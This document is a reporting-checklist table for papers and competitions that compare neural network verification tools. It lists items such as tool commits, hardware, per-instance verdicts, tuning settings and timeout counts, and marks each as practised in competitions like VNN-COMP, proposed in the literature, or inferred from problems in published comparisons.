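This template covers papers as well as competitions. "Practised" means that VNN-COMP or a similar competition already does what the item describes. "Proposed" means that a published source recommends it, and "inferred" means that it follows from problems in published comparisons.

| What to report | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Repository and commit for every tool, including rivals | Practised | VNN-COMP, with the exception of α,β-CROWN's commit |
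| Scripts for installation, preparation and execution | Practised | VNN-COMP |
| Machine type, processor, memory and GPU | Practised | VNN-COMP |
| Network and property files, and the time limit for each instance | Practised | VNN-COMP |
| Verdict and running time for each instance, with the scoring program | Practised | VNN-COMP |
| Counterexamples, and the software version that checked them | Practised | VNN-COMP |
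| A script and seed for drawing new instances | Practised | VNN-COMP |
| A container with the required software | Practised | ARCH-COMP |
| A permanent archive of the tools and results | Practised | SV-COMP |
| The rule for choosing rival tools, and reasons for leaving others out | Proposed | König |
| The instances that only one tool solved | Proposed | König |
| Proofs that another program can check | Proposed | Brix and colleagues |
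| Settings for every tool and benchmark, and who chose them | Inferred | Tuning can change a ranking |
| Results with both default and tuned settings | Inferred | Users and developers need different results |
| The rule for choosing images and radii, with the date of the choice | Inferred | Authors can select favourable ones afterwards |
| The precision and the external solver used in each run | Inferred | Both can change without an error message |
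| Separate counts of timeouts, crashes and unsupported networks | Inferred | A single "unknown" hides the cause |
| Paired counts for the leading tools, grouped by network | Inferred | Images that share a network are not independent |
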